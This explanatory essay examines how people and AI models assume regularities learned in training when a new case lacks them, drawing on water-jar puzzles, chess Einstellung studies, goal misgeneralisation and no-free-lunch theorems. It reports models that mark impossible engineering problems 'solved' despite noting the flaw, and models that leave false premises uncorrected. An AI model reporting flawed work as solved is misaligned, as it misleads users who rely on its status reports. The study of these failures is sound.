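# When models impose learned structure on situations that do not have it

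## What it means to assume a structure that is not there

People and machines that learn from examples come to rely on regularities in those examples. This usually works well, but it goes wrong when a new case lacks a regularity and the learner still assumes it is there.

Water-jar puzzles show how a person can assume a structure that is not there. In each puzzle, the person has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount of water. The same formula solves the first five puzzles: fill B, then pour off A once and C twice. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, that is 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The sixth puzzle has jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6. The person writes down B − A − 2C again and moves on, but that gives 9. The right answer was A − C. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) used both of these puzzles in *Mind the Trap*, an experiment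 on whether meditation makes people less rigid.

Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as j + o − 6. Every expression contained exactly two letters, and the computer always asked for their values before answering. When the researchers then entered 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, Gopher asked, "What's 6?"

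### The terms

A *training regime* is the range of situations a system's training covered. A *structure* is a regularity that holds throughout a training regime and behaviour can rely on. The structure was "B − A − 2C gives the target" for the jar solver and "the expression contains something unknown" for Gopher.

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Language models start with *pretraining*, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the network learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers often follow this with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they don't. After training, a model can still adapt to worked examples in its prompt, called *demonstrations*, without changing its weights. This is *in-context learning*. Gopher's ten dialogues were demonstrations, so the relevant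 training in that case was only about a page long. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* draws a similar distinction in people, between habits of thought that come from a short burst of practice and those that come from years of expertise.

Training data rarely determine which rule a learner ends up with. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. "Go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" earn the same reward in this task. When the trained agents were given pairs of other objects, shape tended to influence their choices more than colour did. Nothing in the reward favoured shape, so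 the preference must have come from the learner. A model's *learned prior* is the set of expectations it has taken from training and brings to a new input.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives later. Most shifts leave a given structure intact. For example, a jar puzzle with larger jars may still obey the old formula. The failure discussed here requires a shift that removes the structure. In some cases the result is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal outside the training regime because that goal did well in training.

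### Three conditions

A system assumes a structure that is not there when all of the following hold:

1. The structure held throughout the training regime.
2. The present input lacks it.
3. The system's behaviour still presupposes it, and the output gives no signal of doubt.

"Presupposes" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about beliefs inside the system. To count, a wrong answer must be one that would make sense if the structure were present, so a random number would not qualify. For example, 9 units of water makes sense as an answer from someone who is still subtracting A and two Cs.

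Language models can rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern even when its words don't support the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string of words with the same grammatical pattern. To test this effect in a controlled setting, the researchers trained open language models called OLMo 2 on data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The models then gave the trained answer about 90% of the time even when key words were replaced with their opposites. When ordinary wording was put into a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell from above 90% to between 40% and 51%. The nonsense example overstates the effect, though, because scrambled words in the familiar pattern produced the trained answer only 13%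 to 24% of the time.

### When the old method still works

With jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, the old formula still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18. But 15 + 3 also gives 18, so someone who uses the long formula wastes effort and still gets the right answer. This is not a case of assuming a structure that is not there, because the structure is still present. Psychologists use the word *Einstellung*, or mental set, both for this case and for the one where the formula fails, so evidence of wasted effort is easily cited as evidence of error.

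Practice with a formula can make people less likely to use a shorter method without stopping them from solving a problem where the formula fails. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied how many practice puzzles students solved by the long formula. Five practice puzzles cut the share of students who took the short route on both of the next two puzzles from 76% to 27%. But every student in the five-puzzle group then solved a puzzle that the formula cannot solve. The imaginary person with the jars of 14, 39 and 8 is therefore less typical than the textbook account suggests.

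Gopher's question is hard to place on either side of this line. After someone answered that 6 is 6, the model returned 8, the correct sum. If only the sum matters, the old routine still worked and just added an extra exchange. But the prompt's instructions were to give the value once all variables were known, so by that standard asking the question was a mistake. The classification depends on what counts as success, which an experimenter needs to decide before looking at the results.

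### Neighbouring failures

Inability is the failure most easily mistaken for a false assumption. When Shah and colleagues turned a trained navigation agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. It had lost its competence, and there is no reason to credit it with any assumption. But a failed test does not prove inability either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence and performance. For example, a child who can work out what other people believe may still fail a test of that ability because the wording of the question confused her.

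A clean way to distinguish assuming that a problem is solvable from being weak at the subject is to pair each impossible problem with a sound version. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 such pairs in mechanics, making one version of each impossible by changing a single value or premise. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate, ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible versions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the ordinary problems but rejected only 7 of the impossible versions, so weakness at mechanics cannot explain the difference. The sound versions also help show whether a model rejects problems for unrelated reasons. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible versions, but this is weak evidence that it noticed the flaws, because it also rejected 14 sound versions, each time citing the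 difficulty of calculating by hand.

Overfitting means learning accidents of a particular sample. If all five practice puzzles happened to have an even target, a learner might pick up the rule "the target is even", and fresh puzzles from the same source would show that the rule is false. A structure in the sense used here holds throughout the training regime, so it would also hold in those fresh puzzles. Good scores on them therefore don't rule out that the model will assume the structure in situations that lack it.

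Assuming a structure that is not there overlaps with hallucination, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI model generates and presents as factual. This definition describes an output, and a false assumption is one possible cause of it. A model that gives the wrong year for a real battle has hallucinated, but it was right to assume that the battle had a year. Questions about things that do not exist are a mixed case. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model running on the user's own device made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. The model behaved as if every question had an answer. It could plausibly have learned this from training, but the result would look the same if it had no reliable record of what exists.

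An assumption can be reasonable and still turn out to be false. A commuter who shows up for the usual train on the day of an unannounced cancellation has made no error, but would be making one by waiting on the platform for the rest of the week. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested AI agents in roughly this situation. Each agent had three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group sometimes changed without notice. The first failed call after a change reflects a reasonable assumption, and two failures are enough to identify the group that works. Yet after a change to a group that had never worked before, deepseek-v4-pro called no working tool in 34% of turns, compared with 6% on a matched branch where nothing changed. For gemini-3.5-flash-lite, the figures were 57% and 19%.

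A model's assumption of structure counts as false only when the input, or feedback on earlier attempts, contains enough evidence to show that the structure is absent. How much evidence is enough is sometimes a matter of judgement.

### Two hard cases

A request can contain a hidden false premise, as when a user asks for a product description and includes a wrong scientific claim in the notes. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks, with up to ten task framings per claim. Inside a task, models failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the claims they had corrected alone, depending on the model. These failures fit the parts of the definition that require a false premise, output that builds on it, and no sign of doubt.

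The training condition is harder to establish. The models may have learned that the material in a work request is sound. But the task framings also included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, and a model that follows instructions would keep quiet for that reason alone. The study shows that the silence is common and that the models could produce the correction, but not whether an assumed structure explains the silence. Cases of this type should count only as possible examples of assumed structure until someone repeats the test without the instruction.

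It is harder to say what counts as signaling doubt. In Yang and Wang's experiment, three recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original "solved". One problem gave a gauge reading that contradicted the physics of the beam, and in most of these replies the model analyzed the beam without the reading. The warning would have reached an engineer who read the whole reply, but not a program that read only the status field.

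Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, raise the same problem in reverse. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026)

 tested such models on questions that take a false claim for granted. When the wording leaned on the claim most heavily, the models left 37% to 70% of the false claims unchallenged. A manual reading of 240 answers that supported a false claim found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning of 57% of them. Doubt that stays in the working and never reaches the answer is of no use to the person who asked. The sensible rule is to count doubt as signalled only if it appears in the part of the output that the recipient relies on, which makes the verdict on Yang and Wang's 11 replies depend on who, or what, reads them.

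### What the evidence has to show

An odd answer to an odd input is weak evidence by itself that a model has carried over a structure from training. An experiment should pass three tests to support that conclusion.

**A control without the training succeeds.** In Crooks and McNeil's study, 95% of students with no practice solved the puzzle on which the old formula fails, compared with 43% of those who had practised on 40 puzzles. The puzzle was therefore not too hard. For neural networks, the equivalent control is a second system whose training lacked the regularity. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased them and shields protected them. An agent trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without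 monsters, largely stopped. Nobody can run this control on a large commercial model, because it would mean repeating the pretraining without the regularity, and most studies of such models use matched inputs instead.

**The effect grows with training.** The success rate on Crooks and McNeil's decisive puzzle stayed between 89% and 100% for students with one, five or ten practice puzzles, then dropped to 75% after 20 and 43% after 40. The trend only just reached statistical significance, with 81 students in six groups. Tiredness is a weak explanation for the decline after 40 puzzles, since those students still got 98% of the practice puzzles right and solved the last of them faster than the groups with less practice. Brown and Young found a comparable effect in their maze agents: a colour or shape that marked the goal in two successive stages of training attracted the agents more strongly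 afterwards than one that marked it only in the second.

**The needed ability is present.** Crooks and McNeil assigned students to groups at random, so the practised groups should have been as able as the unpractised one. With a model, researchers can try to bring the ability out directly. Shah and colleagues propose counting a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, or a better prompt, quickly gets it to perform well. Ye's results show why each model has to be checked separately. Ye added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. The share of turns without a working tool after a change to a new group then fell from 36% to zero for deepseek-v4-pro and from 18% to zero for gpt-5.5. It fell only from 61% to 52% for gemini-3.5-flash-lite, and it rose from 34% to 44% for mimo-v2.5. The first two models were able to switch but had not been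 doing so. Inability could still explain the results for the other two.

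## Einstellung experiments: how people keep a practised method that no longer fits

Psychologists who study practised habits can give one group the practice and withhold it from another, which nobody can do with a large commercial AI model. Abraham Luchins did this in 1942 with the water jar task, and his design is still in use. Later researchers adapted it to chess positions and to computer games that monkeys can play, and *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

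### The water jar task

The jar puzzles described earlier include one of each of the task's three kinds of problem. A *set problem*, such as measuring 100 with jars of 21, 127 and 3, can be solved only with the long formula, B − A − 2C. A *critical problem*, such as measuring 18 with jars of 15, 39 and 3, can be solved with either the long formula or a one-step method, here A + C. An *extinction problem*, such as measuring 6 with jars of 14, 39 and 8, can be solved only with a one-step method, here A − C, and the long formula gives the wrong amount.

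The classic session has five set problems, then two critical problems, then an extinction problem. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that in Luchins's experiments, more than 80% of participants kept using the long formula on the critical problems, and 64% then failed the extinction problem. In a control group that skipped the set problems, only 5% failed the extinction problem, according to a 1959 book by Luchins and Edith Luchins.

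The 64% can include two different mistakes. Someone who writes down B − A − 2C and moves on has assumed that the formula still works. But many of Luchins's participants said that the extinction problem had no solution. They had noticed that the formula failed, but took for granted that there was no other method. Only the first mistake fits the definition of a false assumption used here, since calling a problem insoluble at least signals that something is wrong. Crooks and McNeil scored answers only as correct or incorrect, which does not separate the two mistakes.

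The error is common in both children and adults. When Luchins compared age groups, 68% of 140 fifth-graders failed the extinction problem, as did 56% of 79 college students and 69% of 21 adults with an average age of 43. Intelligence test scores made little difference.

Luchins found that a short warning helped. He had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, and more than half of them used the simplest method on the remaining problems. Most of them evidently had the ability but had not been using it. The warning was also a hint, however, because anyone who heard it could infer that there was something to see. Some of the children treated it as just a few more words to remember.

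Children kept to the practised method more often under pressure. Luchins gave elementary-school children the task as a speed test. Experimenters told them that the principal and teachers would review their results and that the test would count towards their grades, then remarked on how much slower they were than younger children. Some were in tears. Of the 98 children, two used the short method on the critical problems and three solved the extinction problem. Rigidity on the critical problems was 98%, compared with 70% without the pressure, and failure on the extinction problem was 97%, compared with 58%. College students under time pressure gave similar results, even when experimenters had told them beforehand to use the direct method. Fear could also have made the children worse at arithmetic in general. Separating that from a stronger habit would require testing an unpractised class under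 the same pressure.

Greenberg and colleagues found that people with mindfulness training scored lower on rigidity in two experiments. The first compared 14 experienced meditators with 21 people who had signed up for their first retreat. The second randomly assigned 76 people, most of them students, to a mindfulness course or a waiting list. The rigidity score rose by one point for each critical problem solved the long way and for each extinction problem that took over a minute. In the second experiment, the software did not let anyone move on with a wrong answer, so a low score there means fewer detours and delays and shows little about whether meditators would submit fewer wrong answers.

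### How much practice it takes

Luchins thought that the amount of practice made no difference after the first set problem, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil tested his claim with 81 undergraduates. After their set problems, all the students did two critical problems, an extinction problem and two more critical problems.

| Set problems practised | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
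| Short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

After a single set problem, use of the short method on the early critical problems fell from 76% to 22%. After 40 set problems, it was 7%. Luchins was therefore nearly right about critical problems, but wrong about extinction problems, where performance dropped only after 20 or 40 set problems.

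The likely reason is that the two kinds of problem give different feedback. On a critical problem, the formula comes to mind and works, so the student stops looking. The formula gives the wrong answer on an extinction problem, so a student who checks it has to look again. Students with little practice nearly always found the short method when they looked again, but many of those with a lot of practice did not.

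Failing once with the old formula, on the extinction problem, weakened the habit, but less so after more practice. In the group with ten set problems, use of the short method rose from 0% on the critical problems before the extinction problem to 60% on those after it. In the group with 40 set problems, it rose from 7% to 29%.

Some theories of skill predict that very long practice should make people more flexible again, because an automatic routine leaves them enough attention to notice when it is a bad idea. In experiments where babies reach for a hidden object, errors similarly rose and then fell with practice. Crooks and McNeil saw no such recovery, although they point out that 40 problems may be too few to make a four-step calculation automatic.

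After five set problems, more than half of Luchins's college students failed the extinction problem, but none of Crooks and McNeil's did. Crooks and McNeil's groups had only about 13 students each, but chance is not enough to explain the gap. If the true failure rate were 56%, a group of a dozen would have no failures less than once in a thousand experiments. The setting may matter. Crooks and McNeil's students worked alone in cubicles for a point of course credit, while Luchins often tested whole classes, and his speed test shows how much a stressful classroom can strengthen the effect.

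People also often fail after practice in matchstick arithmetic, where the solver corrects a false sum in Roman numerals by moving one stick. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites an experiment by Öllinger and colleagues in which people solved 27 problems by changing one numeral into another, such as an X into a V. Only 10% could then solve a problem that required turning a plus sign into an equals sign. This result is hard to compare with the jar experiments, because many people may not think of taking a plus sign apart even without the practice.

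### Chess players and the smothered mate

Solving five jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert. Chess is better for studying habits that took years to form, and its rating system measures skill precisely. On the scale that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used, the average rated player scores 1500 and the standard deviation is 200.

The main experiment by Bilalić and colleagues used the smothered mate, a trick that chess players learn young. The attacker sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, then gives checkmate. The researchers set up a position in which a smothered mate wins in five moves and a less familiar sequence wins in three. They asked 34 experts to find the shortest win, gave them unlimited time and had them think aloud. Experts who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer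 worked. Another 24 players, weaker than the experts, saw only this second position.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
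| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert could find the three-move win once the familiar win was no longer available. When the familiar win was available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. Its presence lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap that normally makes losing a game almost certain.

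The effect shrank as skill rose, but this could mean that stronger players know more patterns and see the better move at once. A second experiment, with 36 other experts and more ordinary positions, shows that this is part of the explanation. The strongest players saw the best move immediately in half of the cases and Candidate Masters in 9%. The researchers then took the three positions where anyone had seen the best move immediately, and looked only at the cases where it did not come to mind first. International and Grand Masters still found it in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. So stronger players were also better at getting past a first idea. In an easier position, none of the experts missed the better move, but more than half of the average players did.

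In these two experiments the familiar move was always good, but Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tested positions in which it was a blunder. They recruited 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. Each position seemed to offer a well-known checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece made the mate impossible. In one position the familiar move was still useful, and eight players in each group chose it over the best move. In the other three, it lost material or badly weakened White's position. No expert chose it there, and most unrated players avoided it too.

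This resembles the result for jar solvers with little practice. A player who looks a few moves ahead sees that a blunder fails, but looking ahead from a decent move reveals no such failure. The comparison includes only one position with a good familiar move, so some of the difference could come from the positions themselves.

Interviews afterwards revealed a clearer case of players assuming a pattern that the position did not contain. Among the 16 players who chose the useful familiar move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out the checkmate and were playing for it. The mistake did little harm because the move was good for other reasons.

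Experts did much worse when habit led them to reject a move. For a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues chose 12 specialists in one line of play. A standard plan works in the first position. It fails in the second, where a bishop stands on a different square. It works again in the third, where the bishop is still on that square but a knight has also moved. All 12 players solved the first two positions. Four of the five Grand Masters solved the third, but none of the other seven did. Most of the players mentioned the right plan for the third position and then discarded it.

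These players had learned that the plan is bad when the bishop stands on that square, but the rule depended on where the knight was, and the knight had moved. Players notice a blunder once they calculate what follows, but they never see how a good plan they discarded would have turned out, so this kind of false assumption can survive much experience.

Changing the rules of a game removes a regularity more directly. When Frensch and Sternberg altered the rules of bridge in 1989, experts still beat novices but had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the game's structure. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. That is a fair point about expertise, but learned structure can mislead people when a new game looks like the old one. Other studies of this type call for caution. One found that waitresses and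 bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water surface in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite.

### Where attention goes

The Candidate Masters who missed the three-move win had all said they were looking for something shorter. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an eye-tracking experiment with new groups of Candidate Masters that suggests why the earlier players missed it. Players who had the smothered mate available kept looking at its squares, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win. Players who saw the position without the smothered mate divided their attention evenly at first, then settled on the right squares shortly before announcing the answer.

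The three researchers explain this as a loop. A familiar situation brings a familiar idea to mind. The idea draws the person's attention to whatever fits it, and what they then notice makes the idea look right. The person feels open-minded throughout. The researchers suspect that the same process lies behind other errors, such as reporting a black three of hearts as red even after seeing the card for a full second.

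The familiar idea keeps interfering after it stops being useful. Once the smothered mate was gone, experts who had first struggled with the two-solution position took an average of 78 seconds to find the three-move win, while comparable experts who had never seen that position took 37 seconds. Recording only whether a player solved the problem would not show this delay.

Work on the jar problems supports the same conclusion. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* used five jars so that gaze could show which method a person was considering. With jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 and a target of 14, the practised method is 79 − 24 − 41 and the shorter one is 79 − 65. The experiment compared Nagoya University undergraduates who found the shorter method with those who did not. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarizes this line of research as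 showing that people who never switch keep their attention on the parts of the practised solution, and that people who think aloud keep starting with the wrong jar.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of being stuck. Sheridan and Reingold confirmed that players who chose the familiar move kept looking at its corner of the board, while experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. But those experts also often glanced back at the corner, apparently to plan how the pieces there could help, so measuring fixation by total looking time would include some of that planning. And because people look at what they are thinking about, a steady gaze on the familiar squares could be a result of being stuck as well as a cause.

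### Is it rational to keep a working rule?

A person who keeps using a method that works and ignores a shorter one may be acting reasonably, because looking for a better method takes effort and may turn up nothing. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) gives this idea some experimental support. It found that people leave details out of their picture of a task, and that they strike an optimal balance between keeping it simple and keeping it useful.

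*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) puts the choice in mathematical terms. Let R be the set of ideas a person already has, and let C(π, X) be the cost of finding and carrying out a solution π to problem X. The least the person can pay with existing ideas is

C*(X; R) = min C(π, X), taken over every π built from R that solves X.

The paper proposes that a bottleneck in solving problems with existing ideas is the signal to start looking for new ones. Someone whose only idea is B − A − 2C meets no bottleneck on a critical problem, because the formula solves it with modest effort, but meets a complete one on an extinction problem, which the formula can't solve.

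Suppose n problems remain, a shorter method exists with probability p, it would save s seconds on each problem, and finding it takes c seconds. As a rough estimate, searching for it saves time on average when n × p × s > c. Crooks and McNeil's students in the group with 40 set problems took about 18 seconds on the last one, and only four critical problems followed. Even a method that took no time would have saved them little more than a minute. They had also just seen 40 problems with no shortcut, which is a good reason to think p is small. It was therefore reasonable for them to keep using the long formula on the critical problems.

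The same argument does not apply to the 57% of that group who failed the extinction problem, where the formula produced no answer. It also does not easily explain what some students did next. In the group with 20 set problems, 75% solved the extinction problem, which requires the short method, but only 38% used the short method on both of the problems that followed. So at least 37% of the group went back to the long method at least once, even though they had already done the work of finding the short one.

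Saving effort is also a weak explanation for the chess results. The researchers had asked players to find the shortest win and set no time limit. Yet players who missed the three-move win stopped looking after a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players spent. Stopping so early makes sense only if they thought they would have found a shorter win by then.

Experts seem to overestimate how often chess players find the shorter solution. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other experts both the familiar solution and the shorter one, and asked how many players would find the shorter one. They guessed 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but only 18% and 0% did. Having just seen the answer probably made it look easier than it was. Still, a player this confident of noticing a shorter solution could correctly weigh the effort of searching further against the expected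 benefit and stop far too soon.

### Shortcuts in plain sight

Keeping a practised method may be reasonable if searching for a better one takes effort. A fairer test of that defence needs a shortcut that takes almost no effort to find. Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, used a computer game that needs no language. Players learned to select a striped square, then a dotted square, then a blue triangle that appeared once they had selected both squares. In half of the 192 test trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and selecting it straight away earned the same reward.

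All 20 capuchins and all seven rhesus macaques that finished training used the shortcut in more than 5% of the trials that offered it. Only 22 of 56 undergraduates did. About 70% of the monkeys took the shortcut the first time it appeared, compared with one student. In an earlier, harder version of the game, baboons took the shortcut 99% of the time, while only 7.5% of the human players used it in more than 5% of trials.

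The monkeys had more to gain from the shortcut and less to lose, which can explain part of this difference. They often made mistakes on the long sequence, and each mistake lost them a banana-flavoured pellet. The students made few mistakes and got course credit however they played. Unlike the monkeys, they also made more errors on the long sequence just after using the shortcut.

Among the students who used the shortcut at all, half had not tried it by about the 43rd trial that offered it, and one started at the 91st of 96. If they were weighing up the savings, they should have looked for a shortcut earlier, when more trials remained. Watzek and colleagues suggest that boredom, or the slow build-up of wasted time, eventually made the students try something else.

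The researchers hypothesised that limited working memory pushes monkeys towards shortcuts, so they made the long sequence easier to remember and predicted that players would use the shortcut less. But the monkeys kept using it, and the students used it more than students had in the harder version. The researchers now lean towards the idea that people put the rule into words and so hold on to it more firmly. The students needed a median of 56 training trials, the macaques 1,008 and the capuchins 2,316, but the number a player needed did not predict shortcut use.

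These results don't show that monkeys and apes are generally more flexible than people. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) cites a study in which chimpanzees often failed to find new uses for familiar tools. People also vary in how rigid they are. In the harder version of the game, children aged seven to ten were at least four times as likely as adults to take the shortcut, though more than half of the children still didn't. Among the Himba, a seminomadic people in Namibia, 60% to 70% did not adopt it, a lower share than among American undergraduates.

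Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, tracked undergraduates' gaze during the harder version to check whether they had overlooked the triangle, as the attention account would suggest. Before starting the long sequence, the students looked at the triangle's position more often when the triangle was there than when it was not. But 60 of the 67 students used the shortcut in no more than half of the trials that offered it. In a questionnaire, 29 of those 60 indicated that they had noticed the triangle appearing early.

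So the attention account does not explain this case, although it may still be right about chess. A chess player has to work out a three-move mate from pieces that look no different from the others, whereas the triangle was the only symbol on the screen when the students chose. People can fail to find an alternative, or they can see it and not try it. Eye movements towards the familiar solution are evidence only of failing to find one.

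Pope-Caldwell and Washburn then removed the need to search for the shortcut. Halfway through, 34 of the students watched a video of someone using it, and the other 33 watched a video of the long sequence. The number of students who used the shortcut in more than half of the trials rose from 4 to 24 in the first group and stayed at 3 in the second. The defence that searching takes effort fits the 20 students who changed, but not the ten who had seen the shortcut work, knew how to do it and almost never used it, even though the long sequence took more time.

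Those ten may have believed that they were not supposed to use it. Similarly, when Luchins showed people the short method for the jars, some replied, "You did not teach us that method." The video could also have worked partly by giving students permission to use the shortcut. If so, the 20 who switched are weaker evidence for the search-cost defence than they seem. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn did not separate students who thought they could not take the shortcut from those who thought they should not, though no one's questionnaire answers suggested deliberate avoidance.

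One proposed explanation is that people overestimate how stable a task is, and so assume that the method that was best at the start will stay the best. School may encourage this, since so many exercises have one correct method. Luchins reported more rigidity in remedial arithmetic classes, where children did a lot of rote practice, but these children differ from others in more than how they practise, so the rote practice may not be the cause. Telling students not to be afraid to try something new made them use the shortcut more often, but half still used the long sequence.

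## Why every learner assumes some structure, and what training adds

Someone who keeps using the long jar formula may be overestimating how stable the task is. But a learner that assumed no stability would gain nothing from practice, since the next puzzle could follow any rule.

### Many rules fit the same examples

*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argues that a machine learning program can't generalize from examples alone. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules disagree about new cases. The formula B − A − 2C fits five practice puzzles, but so does "use B − A − 2C five times, then switch to A − C". A learner that only checks whether a rule fits the examples can't choose between these two, so it can't predict the solution to the sixth puzzle. It needs some other reason to prefer one rule, which is called its inductive bias.

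*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which a bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two tastes good. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four possible outcomes, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four outcomes, a learner that expects the pattern to continue therefore scores the same as one that expects it to reverse.

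*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general formula for how many rules fit the data a learner has seen. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) rules still fit. At any unseen input, exactly 1/k of those rules give each possible output. A learner that treats all these rules as equally likely can therefore only guess at unseen inputs, however much data it has. Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, and Wolpert and Schaffer published the first ones for machine learning in the 1990s.

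Some rules feel so natural that we easily forget they are a choice. In one of Ebtekar and colleagues' examples, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The obvious rule is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for an input of 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits just as well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it gives 9 for an input of 0. A general preference for low-degree polynomials would favor f(x) = x here, but it would do badly on other rules that people also find simple, such as rounding down to the nearest ten.

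Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats every conceivable rule as equally likely, which amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. If the world has regularities, learners that expect the right ones do better. Wolpert's result still supports a more modest conclusion, that no algorithm working from data alone can succeed everywhere, so each one must have a bias.

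Past success can't justify a bias by itself. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to whole problems as well as to single data points, so without some prior preference, the problems a learner has already met give it no information about the next one. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature has one fixed rule from birth and dies if it gives a wrong answer. If every possible rule is equally common at first, the creatures that survive the tests on 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on the fourth day. They do better only if rules like the true one were more common to begin with.

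Whether assuming structure is a fault therefore depends on which structure a learner assumes and how firmly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes *restriction biases*, which exclude some rules, from *soft biases*, which only favor some rules over others. A jar solver who could consider only formulas that start with B would never find A − C, however often the old formula failed. One who preferred the old formula could drop it after the first failure. Crooks and McNeil's students behaved like the second solver after five practice puzzles, but more than half of those who had practiced on 40 did not.

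### Built-in bias and learned bias

A neural network's bias comes partly from its design and partly from its training data. The design includes the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the format of the inputs, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The bias that comes from the training data is the learned prior. Researchers can separate the two sources by holding one fixed and varying the other.

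In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. They held the data fixed and varied how many earlier positions the network could use. They then checked which physical quantities they could recover from the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula.

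When the network had two positions to work from, it computed the force of gravity. The formula recovered 99.9% of the variation in force but only about 90% of the variation in the shape of the orbit. With 100 positions, it recovered 99.8% of the variation in shape and about 90% of the variation in force. This second network had in effect learned to fit an ellipse to past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton explained the ellipse by a force. It also made the more accurate long-range predictions. Both structures were present in the orbits, and which one the network relied on depended on a design choice, the number of positions it was given.

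The best-known built-in bias is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. It often helps, but not always. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks whose activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, were learned for each dataset. In the cases studied, these networks generalised better than standard ones by learning more complex functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) applies a similar method to transformers and finds that the improved designs are quite specific to the task.

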